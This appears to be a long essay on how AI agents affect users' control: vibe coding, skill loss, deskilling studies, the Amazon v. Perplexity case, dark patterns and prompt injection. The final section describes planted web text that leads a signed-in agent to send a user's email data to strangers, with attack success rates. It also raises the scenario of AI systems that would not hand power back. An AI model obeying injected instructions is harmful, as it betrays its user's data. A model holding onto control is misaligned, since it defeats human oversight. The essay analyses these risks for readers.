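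Copilot did extend what some of these programmers could make. One had worked mainly on the parts of programs that users never see, because designing screens without sight was difficult. He now describes a screen to Copilot, has it check a picture of the result, and asks a sighted colleague to look at it. The screens are basic but usable.

Without an assistant, many blind users often have to ask a sighted person for help. Some AskEase participants said they had often relied on others and hoped to do so less. Relying on software may well suit them better, since it is available at any hour and they don't have to ask a favour. But AskEase was less reliable with programs whose buttons lack proper labels, and these programs are also hard to use with a screen reader alone. If companies relied on agents instead of labelling their buttons, blind users would find it harder to manage without an agent.

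### Having a tool made to order

For someone who sees well but can't program, the main limit is that software does only what its makers planned. Litt, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Malleable software*, an essay from the research lab Ink & Switch, that people should be able to reshape their software as readily as a cook rearranges a kitchen. One author worked on a team that tracked its projects with index cards on a wall and often invented new ways of arranging them. When the team moved to a web-based tracker, it had to give up a special zone of cards because the software couldn't show one.

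Users have long been able to change their programs in limited ways. Settings offer only the choices the developer included. Plug-ins can change a program only where its maker allows. Browser extensions can go further, as ad blockers do, but they can't change what happens on a company's servers. Anyone may alter open-source software, but even changing the colour of a button usually takes considerable skill.

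People can now describe the program they want and have an AI system write it. Programmers call this "vibe coding" when the person judges the result mainly by running it and asks for changes in words. Litt and colleagues (2025) used it to make a workout timer with their own exercise plan. They think vibe coding has great potential but doesn't solve the whole problem, because an AI coding tool can't do much with the closed programs that people already use. They call their essay, *New essay*, a manifesto, and it doesn't test its claims.

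Even so, having a new tool made can give people back some of the control they lose when they delegate a job. Instead of telling an agent to delete the duplicates, the owner of the 2,000 photographs could ask it for a small program that shows each pair of similar pictures side by side, with a button that moves the unwanted one to the Trash. At five seconds a pair, 300 pairs would take 25 minutes. The owner would choose every picture by eye, in small, easily reversed steps, much as Shneiderman wanted interfaces to work.

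### Where people who can't program get stuck

Some people without programming skills do build useful software. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes how a professor who teaches pupils aged 6 to 11 made an app for managing school trips. She wrote a detailed specification, had Google's AI Studio build the app from it, tested the result and got the bugs corrected. The AI made significant mistakes. She worked entirely in Romanian, so she didn't need English. Similarly, one participant in the Morae study used a Chinese website by typing commands in Polish.

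The professor had more experience than a typical beginner. She was already skilled with several applications, had completed an online course on Google's AI tools, and had built a portfolio of more than 20 pieces of work with them. She also co-wrote the paper. Her case shows that a determined non-programmer can succeed, but not how many others would.

*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of blogs, forums and similar accounts, found that quick success was the most common experience, at 64%, while 11% involved a breakdown or an abandoned project. The accounts come from both professional developers and beginners, and people who give up quickly have less reason to write about it, so the failure rate for non-programmers is probably higher.

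Users can get stuck in what a commenter in *Good Vibrations?* (2025) calls a "prompt spiral", where the agent loses track of what it has already tried and keeps offering the same wrong fix. A programmer can read the code and correct it, but someone who can't read code has to reword the request, start again or find help.

The largest comparison of these groups is *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026), a survey of 162 people who build software this way, divided equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. The three groups had similar opinions of the code's strengths and weaknesses, but less experienced people relied more on rewording their requests than on finding the fault themselves. They also had more trouble understanding the code when something went wrong. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only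 people who said they never checked it were non-developers.

The survey relied on people's accounts of their own habits and reached only those who had used such tools. Still, it suggests that warning beginners about faulty code won't help much, because they already know about the problem and lack the means to deal with it. Fawzy and colleagues also cite research in which people without training often couldn't reliably find errors even after an explicit warning.

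It is harder to say whether non-programmers need to learn some programming. *Vibe coding* (2025), a study of videos of people building software with AI, concluded that expertise was essential to success, but it also notes that everyone in the videos was already an experienced programmer. The professor's app shows that expertise is not always essential, and models have improved a great deal since early 2025.

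Litt and colleagues borrow the idea of a "gentle slope" from a 1990 paper by Allan MacLean and his collaborators. On such a slope, each small increase in what a person can change takes only a small increase in skill. In a spreadsheet, for example, a beginner can type in a number, later change a label, and eventually adjust a formula that someone else wrote. With AI, the first step takes very little skill, since anyone who can describe an app can try to build one. But when the AI can't repair its own mistake, the user may next have to learn to program, which takes far more skill.

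Having to describe a small change to an AI can also be awkward. Litt and colleagues want people to be able to make the tiniest adjustments directly. The first-time Manus user who struggled to remove a block of text from a slide had a similar problem.

Security faults are more worrying than visible faults because a user may never notice them. A teacher can check whether an app adds up the cost of a trip correctly by trying it, but that won't tell her whether a stranger could read the pupils' names and addresses. Even among the developers whom Baumann and colleagues studied, new security flaws were more common where the agent wrote nearly all the code. According to research cited by Fawzy and colleagues, users tend to think AI-written code is more secure than it is. An agent can look for such flaws and repair many of them, but someone has to think to ask it to.

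### Does changing an unreadable tool count as control?

A natural objection is that people don't control a program they can't read. They can only ask an AI system to change it, much as they used to ask a software company, although they now get an answer within minutes and usually get the change they asked for.

But few users could read the code of their old software either, so if control required reading code, hardly anyone would ever have had control over a computer. Most people who write letters in Word have never seen its code, and Microsoft wouldn't let them change it if they had. They control Word by learning what it does and undoing what they don't like.

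This reply is right about what users need to understand, but it leaves out the checking that other people used to do for them. Professional programmers had read the old software's code, testers had tried to break it, and millions of other customers had run into its faults first. A teacher who made an app last weekend understands its code at least as well as she understands Word's, but she may be its only user, and perhaps nobody has read its code.

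A shared tool can recover some of this. Litt and colleagues expect that only a few members of a family, school or company will need the skill to make larger changes, and that the others can use those changes. Their prototype, Patchwork, also keeps a version history of each tool, so a user who dislikes a change can go back to the version that worked without understanding why the new one doesn't.

Changing a tool therefore counts as control over whatever the user can observe and reverse. Someone who asks for a larger button, a new column or a different order can see whether they got it. They also gain authority they didn't have with a settings menu, because they decide which functions exist, not only which to switch on. They don't gain the same control over what stays hidden in normal use. For example, the owner of the photo-comparison program can see that a picture has left the screen, but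 not whether it went to the Trash or was permanently deleted. They can find out by first trying the program on a few copied pictures and then opening the Trash.

A blind programmer who designs screens is a good model for handling faults that no simple test will reveal. He can read the code but can't see what it draws. He still decides what the program should do, checks what he can and asks a sighted colleague about the rest, so few people would say he has no control over it. A teacher with a home-made app can see the screen but can't read the code. That hardly matters for a workout timer, but if the app will hold her pupils' details, she should first ask someone who can read the code to check it.

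## Whether users keep the skill to work without the assistant

The teacher can get help with her app only if someone she knows still reads code. If new programmers leave the coding to agents, such people may become harder to find. Ordinary users may also lose skills, on a smaller scale. Someone who delegates a job to save an hour today may be unable in a few years to do it themselves, or to tell whether an agent has done it well.

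Bainbridge predicted that plant operators would lose the skills they didn't practise. For a computer user, losing some skill could also lead to losing more, because getting worse at a job makes delegating it more attractive. In the earlier illustration, the photograph job came to 167 minutes by hand and 103 minutes with an agent that moved duplicates to the Trash. Suppose that after two years without practice the owner would need 220 minutes by hand, and that a check would catch only a quarter of the 60 misfiled pictures instead of half. Delegating would then come to almost 126 minutes. The owner would be worse off either way, but the advantage of delegating would have grown from 64 minutes to more than 94.

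These numbers are invented, and they assume that the agent doesn't improve. Evidence on whether skills weaken comes mostly from programming and medicine. It covers both people who never learn a skill because an assistant does the work and experts who already have the skill.

### Learning something new with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 programmers, run through a research programme at Anthropic. All of them programmed in Python at least once a week, and none had used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Everyone had written instructions and web search, and half also had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now old but could write correct answers to both tasks. Everyone then took a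 14-question quiz about Trio without using AI.

The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (*p* = 0.010). Anthropic's own summary gives averages of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person supervising an agent most needs.

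The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average. Everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. But some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort most of the assistant's users into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time in minutes | Average quiz score |
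|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then questioned it about the result | 2 | 24 | 86% |

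The seven people who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. Two others delegated as much of the writing as the four fastest people did, but questioned the assistant afterwards. They took less than five minutes longer than those four and scored more than twice as high.

Two people is a very small sample, though, and nobody assigned participants to these groups. A curious or able programmer may ask more questions and would probably also do well on a quiz without an assistant. The randomised comparison shows that having the assistant reduced learning on average, but not that someone who usually delegates work to it would learn much more by also asking it a few questions.

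The recordings suggest why people learned less with AI. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, while the typical participant with AI ran into one, and fixing some of those errors required working out how Trio behaves. Extra effort didn't always help, since people who retyped the assistant's code scored no better than people who pasted it.

Participants noticed some of the loss. Those with the assistant rated their own learning lower, and some wrote that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. Noticing this may not be enough to change what people do. In an early pilot, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next pilot about a quarter of participants broke the rule despite a stricter warning. They were crowd workers, who had good reason to finish quickly, but many ordinary users are also in a hurry when they work on their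 computers.

The experiment took about an hour, so it can't show what anyone remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because agents need even less from the user than a chat assistant does. That seems likely. How much it matters depends on whether the person will ever need the skill. Someone whose agent handles Trio reliably may never have to think about Trio.

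*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes why it is hard to go beyond controlled experiments. These experiments have repeatedly found that AI can improve people's work while they use it and leave their later ability to work without it unchanged or lower, but the studies are small. Companies' usage records cover many more people but don't show what those people can do alone. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

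### Experts after a period of assistance

Programmers learning a new library had no existing skill with it to lose. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors had the software on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

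Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But the average number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed.

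Other things also changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795, so the doctors may have been busier as well as seeing different patients. The largest falls came at the centres that had started with the highest rates, which could partly be a return to normal after a few unusually good months. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study has no record of how long doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects what they find.

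The study's own figures give another reason for doubt. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is lower than their unaided rate before it was introduced. Chance could explain that difference. But if doctors had only become worse at working without help, their assisted rate should have been at least as high as that earlier rate, so the patients or the workload may account for part of the fall in their unaided rate.

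*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. Another trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

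| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. The less experienced doctors did better while they had it, but almost all of that gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

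Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish result may therefore reflect a habit of looking less carefully, which fades once doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish doctors still had the skill but weren't fully using it.

The Norwegian trial can't rule out lasting harm either. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice during the trial, which could hide a loss of skill, and three of them did no more than 25 examinations in the final phase. The trial also used different software and a different measure of success.

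The distinction between a lapse and a lasting loss matters for computer users too. Someone who has grown careless about checking folders can start checking again, but someone who has forgotten where a program keeps its deleted files has to relearn it, possibly while trying to recover one. Neither medical study shows how long everyday computer skills last. Researchers could borrow the Norwegian design and time people on a filing job before they get an agent, during a year of using it, and after they give it up. They should also plant errors to see whether people get worse at noticing them.

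### Handing over decisions as well as tasks

People ask assistants for judgement as well as labour. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Most of the team work at Anthropic or the University of Toronto. One Claude model filtered out conversations with no bearing on the question, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks:

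- The assistant might distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.
- The user might let the assistant make moral judgements for them.
- The user might hand over actions that ought to express their own values, such as what to write to a partner.

The researchers call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a conversation seldom shows what a person did next or what they value. Severe risk to beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe forms of the other two risks each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Signs that harm had followed were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% a user had taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some had written that "it wasn't me" after sending a message the assistant drafted.

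These shares are small, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. The risk also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate level of one of the three risks, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have taken on a false belief, but well below average when users had acted against their values, probably because many of them had already expressed regret.

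Training a model simply to earn thumbs-up might therefore teach it to encourage users to defer to it. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model of the kind Anthropic uses in training on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt an assistant into taking over. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed how often the answers were disempowering. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it also means that this training wouldn't correct the problem.

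The analysis provides little evidence about lost computer skills. The researchers filtered out purely technical work, and under their definitions, asking an agent to sort photographs wouldn't count as disempowering. They also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether a person became more dependent over a year. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether the assistant, its users or the people who leave ratings had changed.

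### Losing agency without noticing

An hour-long experiment and a survey of single conversations could both miss a loss made up of many small decisions. In a report from the research organisation RAND, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose tracking such a loss in groups with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. In that theory, a coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if removing any one member would end that power.

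In a committee of three people who decide by majority, any two can decide the outcome, so there are three minimal winning coalitions, all human. If two AI systems are each given a vote, any three of the five voters can decide the outcome. There are then ten minimal winning coalitions, only one of which consists entirely of people. Each person still has a vote, but all three must now agree to be sure of getting their way.

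Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. They describe three ways for people to lose power: organisations can remove them from decisions, give AI systems a share in decisions, as in the committee, or let AI systems choose which options people see. The last of these happened on a small scale when the agent put one flavour of sparkling water in a blind user's basket without mentioning the others. The user could still have refused that flavour, but couldn't have preferred one they hadn't heard of.

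In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. The definition doesn't specify the members, so the coalition could be a small group of powerful people or a group of machines. The measure of membership distinguishes the two cases.

In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says there may be no "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose control. Each decision to delegate can make sense, and the change may feel like a relief. He gives three reasons people might be unable to reverse it: the AI systems in charge might not hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it, and removing the systems might cost too much.

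The model assumes that control is the power to settle a group's choices, and that AI systems can count as members of the group. That fits a committee better than one person managing their own files. The model also describes what an erosion of agency would look like, but doesn't show that one is happening. Showing that would require data on real decisions over time, and the data could be hard to interpret. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, but people also override less often when the recommendations improve.

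A long series of sensible choices ends badly if each choice does harm that the person doesn't notice, or makes the next choice harder to refuse. Fading skill could do both, as in the photograph job, where the agent looked more attractive as the owner became less competent. But the owner can break the pattern at any time by sorting one folder by hand, which is much easier than removing AI systems from a government department.

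Boudreaux says his agency has grown in many ways, because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to make. He tries to write down his own ideas before he asks a model, since he worries he would otherwise accept whatever it offers.

### The comparison with calculators

People have given up skills to machines before without obviously losing control. Many can't do long division in their heads, and few could run a computer by typing commands, as most users once had to, but machines now let them work out a mortgage in seconds and use programs they have never seen before. Sharma and colleagues argue that a sailor who has GPS loses no important power by forgetting how to steer by the stars.

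In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to medicine. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and give more attention to other parts. A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps could spend more time checking that the camera has seen the whole bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it with calculators and autopilot.

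The two comparisons have different implications, because hardly anyone makes calculator users practise long division in case the calculator fails, but pilots have to stay able to fly by hand. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors cite research in which heavy automation weakened pilots' manual skills. They also say they meant their own study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. Van de Sande and colleagues themselves want hospitals to schedule work with the AI switched off and to measure doctors' performance with and without it.

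Forgetting long division is safe partly because calculators are cheap, interchangeable, and give the same correct answer every time. A person who has lost the skill can still catch most serious mistakes with a rough estimate. For example, 19 times 21 should be about 400, so an answer of 3,990 means that they mistyped something. Agents are becoming more like calculators for narrow, repetitive jobs. If several competing agents can all rename 2,000 files by date, and the user can glance at the names afterwards, the user has little reason to keep practising the task by hand.

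The calculator comparison is weaker for the rest of the photograph job. A calculator user decides exactly what to calculate, but an owner who asks for pictures "by event" leaves the agent to decide what counts as an event. A rough estimate won't reveal that the agent has treated a three-day wedding as three events, and an owner who hasn't looked through the pictures for years may not remember that it was one. Shen and Tamkin's result adds to this concern, because the ability that suffered most was finding faults. The maker of an online agent can also withdraw it, whereas a calculator keeps working whatever happens to its maker.

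Graphical interfaces are a closer precedent for AI assistants than calculators are, because they also replaced a skill that most users needed, typing commands. But people who forgot the commands could still see and undo what they had done, and users of an agent that works out of sight won't automatically be able to do so.

Users who delegate a job to an agent need to keep the skill of checking it more than the skill of doing it. Becoming slow at sorting thousands of pictures matters less than forgetting how to open a folder, count what is in it, find the Trash and restore a file from a backup. Those checking skills take a few minutes to practise, but someone who has only ever asked an agent to manage their files may never have learned them.

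## Companies, websites and attackers that share control of the assistant

Users can keep their skills and still lose an agent if the company withdraws it. Some of the first-time users whom Shome and colleagues observed were learning to work with OpenAI's Operator. OpenAI later folded Operator into a product called ChatGPT agent and closed Operator's website. It now states on its help page *ChatGPT agent* that this product "is no longer available" either. ChatGPT agent was released on 17 July 2025, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, so it lasted less than a year and a half. OpenAI now directs users to ChatGPT Work. They may well be better off, but they had no say in the change and couldn't keep the old version.

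### What the maker decides

Makers also control the assistant in smaller ways that affect every job. While ChatGPT agent was available, a subscriber on the $20 plan could give it 40 requests a month. It wouldn't visit websites on OpenAI's blocklist. Some OpenAI staff and contractors could open a user's chats and screenshots to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user had opted out, improve the models. In large organisations, the agent was off by default, and the employer decided whether anybody could use it.

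The maker also chooses the model. The AI Agent Index records that OpenAI retires older models, and a new model may interpret the same sentence differently. An owner who has learned that "delete the duplicates" leaves near-identical photos of a cake alone may have to relearn what the command does after an update. Agents can also refuse a request, which isn't a risk when someone drags files between folders by hand. ChatGPT refused in the tests described earlier, citing OpenAI's safety checks.

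A company can quickly change an assistant's limits, as OpenAI did with the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work. The browser runs on a remote computer and keeps working when the user's own machine is off. In July 2026, OpenAI told users to keep to public websites that needed no sign-in or payment. On 25 August, OpenAI added a way to sign in, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*.

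According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent pauses when it reaches a login page, and a second model checks the page for signs of phishing. The user types the password into a separate form, along with a security code if the site requires one. OpenAI says that the model can't see the password and that the company doesn't store it. But the remote browser keeps a cookie, a small piece of data the website uses to recognize a logged-in user, so it stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires. Notebookcheck points out that such a cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or the code.

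Users have a fair amount of control over this. By default, the agent asks before it opens a new website, and users can block individual sites or delete stored sessions. OpenAI advises against the setting that allows every site, and says the agent will ask for confirmation before a payment or booking, even on a site the user has approved. The main weakness is that the session is stored on a machine the user never sees, so someone who signed in once in September may not remember in December that the agent still has access.

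A privacy setting gives users control only if it works. In November 2026, two users of Perplexity's browser, Comet, sued the company. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports their claim that Comet kept collecting the address of every page they visited after they had turned this collection off. One had used Comet for banking, the other to research a child custody case. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* (2026) stresses that no court or independent investigator has confirmed the claim. If it is true, the setting led users to believe they had stopped the collection when they had not.

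OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets people log in to other services with their ChatGPT account. Companies generally keep the right to close the online accounts they run, so a person who loses their ChatGPT account could also be locked out of services unrelated to AI, unless they had set up another way to log in.

Makers of operating systems and app stores have held similar powers for years. In most countries, iPhone owners can install apps only from Apple's store. But software on a user's own device usually keeps working after its maker stops supporting it. Windows 10 computers still ran after Microsoft ended regular support in October 2025, though they became riskier to use. If an agent exists only on its maker's servers, users can't keep running it after the maker shuts it down. An operating system's maker also mostly decides which programs can run and what they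 can access, whereas an agent's maker influences the choices the agent makes during each task, such as which of two copies of a photograph is better.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent could also free people from somebody else's control. A shop decides what customers see first on its website, and it can sell the best places. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* puts Amazon's 2025 advertising revenue at roughly $68.6 billion. An agent told to find the cheapest sparkling water might ignore the order and the ads, which gives a shop a reason to keep agents out. OpenAI tells its users that a site may block the cloud browser even if the same page opens normally in their own browser.

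The main legal test so far is Amazon's case against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a customer's own Amazon account. Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer dated 31 October 2025, gives Amazon's version of events. According to the letter, Perplexity was placing orders in November 2024 through Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's assistant working in customers' accounts while the browser identified itself as Google Chrome. Perplexity refused to label the assistant. Amazon then put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got past it. Amazon sued in November 2025.

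Amazon made three main complaints. It wanted agents to identify themselves and accept its decision on whether to let them in. It argued that customers got a worse deal, because an agent might miss the best price or the option to add an item to an existing delivery. And it said Comet put customers' data at risk, citing reports that attackers could trick the assistant with planted text.

Perplexity replied that customers were using their own accounts through a tool they chose. The company called the lawsuit a "bald attempt" to keep out agents that "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Perplexity also argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

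On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon while the two companies' case continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the judge relied on an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, and found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Under this reasoning, a customer's permission wasn't enough once Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out. The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, suspended the injunction eight days later while it considered the case.

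Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the AI research group EleutherAI joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Perplexity. The News/Media Alliance (2026), an association of publishers, backed Amazon.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court's reasoning depended on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, and the customer's computer then communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the customer was the one who "accessed" Amazon, with Perplexity's help. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes their view that the assistant is "a tool,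 not a person" under the statute. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could make ordinary people who use agents criminals. They found Amazon's evidence about bad purchases weak and its security concerns unconvincing.

The ruling covers only the federal hacking law and its Californian counterpart, and the judges predicted who is likely to win without deciding the case. They also left open whether they would rule differently if a company's own servers contacted the website. OpenAI's cloud browser runs on a remote computer, so it can keep working after the user shuts the laptop. Agents like this may turn out to have the least legal protection.

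Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider and lost again on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Eslinger's *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (2026) reports that the trial judge indicated at a hearing on 20 November that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. On 1 December, Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reported that the latest ruling removed parts of the amended case but let Amazon proceed with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, which Amazon still has to prove.

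### Whose permission an agent needs

In a footnote, the appeals court said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for customers. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Meta launched an agent called Muse in September and declined to remove Amazon from it, so Amazon blocked it. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The August ruling protects Perplexity from one kind of claim, but customers are still bound by Amazon's terms.

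Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments appear with McCarthy's article, sees problems whether or not websites can set up barriers by contract. If they can, people may take on legal risks without knowing it whenever they visit a site. But Amazon had made its wishes clear, and website owners need some power to keep out hostile visitors.

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says must respect a restaurant's refusal to take part. The comparison fits an app that resells a restaurant's meals better than it fits a customer's own assistant, which is more like a friend sent out with a shopping list. But a friend wouldn't send pictures of the customer's account to a technology company, and the trial judge counted the transfer of private data against Perplexity.

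There are good reasons for Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves, such as tracing fraud. ChatGPT agent did so by attaching a digital signature to every request it sent to a website. But a site that can recognise an agent can also block it, so a rule that required agents to identify themselves without requiring sites to admit them would let each site decide whether people could use agents there.

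Even if agents win access, users may just have a new gatekeeper. Thompson (2026), in *Apps, Agents, and Aggregation*, calls agents "the ultimate Aggregators", his term for companies that attract so many users that suppliers have to deal with them. A shopper on Amazon can scroll past a sponsored bottle of water to see the others, but someone whose agent returns a single bottle sees no alternatives and would have trouble noticing if the agent's maker took money to favour a seller. In the field study by Peng and colleagues, people were unaware of the alternatives even though nobody had paid to hide them.

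Competition could prevent this if people can easily switch agents. ECNS (2026), in a commentary on a phone industry conference, suggested that agents might force large companies to open up their services, or that the companies might block each other's agents and leave users worse off. Amazon's treatment of Muse looks like the second outcome, though it is only one dispute and may end in a deal.

### Agents that fall for misleading pages

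An agent frees its user from a page's design only if the design doesn't work on the agent. "Dark patterns" are page designs that push people into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box for premium delivery. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 600 invented pages with one dark pattern each and on 100 copied from real websites. Every page allowed the agent to complete the user's task and avoid the trick. With the tricks removed from the invented pages, the agents succeeded at least 98% of the time and never reached the outcome the trick was meant to produce.

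The invented pages that used the tricks worked on agents in 60% to 79% of attempts, depending on the agent, and on people in 31%. The rates varied a lot with the kind of trick.

| Kind of dark pattern | People | GPT-5 | o3 with the Browser-Use software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking in costs or items | 54.5% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| False urgency | 22.7% | 76.8% | 50.0% |
| Misdirection | 23.3% | 50.9% | 56.3% |
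| Claims about what others buy | 17.7% | 88.6% | 60.0% |
| Obstacles in the way of an option | 44.0% | 95.9% | 85.7% |
| Forced extra steps | 33.8% | 65.0% | 66.7% |

Unlike people, these agents had not learned to ignore messages such as "12 others are viewing this item". Hidden extras fooled people and agents about equally often. The invented pages may exaggerate the overall gap between agents and people, because the researchers used an agent's attempts to make the tricks harder. But on the pages from real websites, the tricks worked on agents in 55% to 71% of attempts, compared with 33% for people.

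Cuvin and colleagues also found that larger models, and models given more time to reason, were more susceptible. But in their main comparison, the tricks worked less often on GPT-5 than on the older GPT-4o. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) found that the agents that completed the most tasks were among the easiest to manipulate. A partial explanation is that an agent that gives up before the checkout can't fall for a trick there. All of these models are at least a year old, and current ones may score differently.

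Human supervision gives some protection against dark patterns. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared agents, people, and people supervising an agent on 16 kinds of dark pattern. One agent agreed to personalised advertising because it mistook a misleading question for a required step in subscribing to a channel. Agents that recognised a trick often carried on anyway to finish the task. People who supervised an agent avoided more of the tricks, but they concentrated on what the agent was doing and paid less attention to the rest of the page.

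These findings partly support Amazon's claim that an agent may make bad purchases, but they don't justify leaving it to the shop to fix the problem, because the shop may have designed the misleading page.

### Instructions from strangers

Unlike dark patterns, which also work on people, prompt injection is aimed at the agent, and the user may never see it. An agent receives its user's request and the contents of web pages, emails and files as one stream of text. It has to work out which parts are instructions to follow, so an attacker plants text that looks like an instruction. For example, an agent looking for a restaurant might read a comment with instructions to send private information from the user's email to a stranger. The attacker doesn't need the user's password, because the agent is already signed in.

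Measured success rates for attacks vary widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found much higher rates, from 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 66.2% for GPT-5.2.

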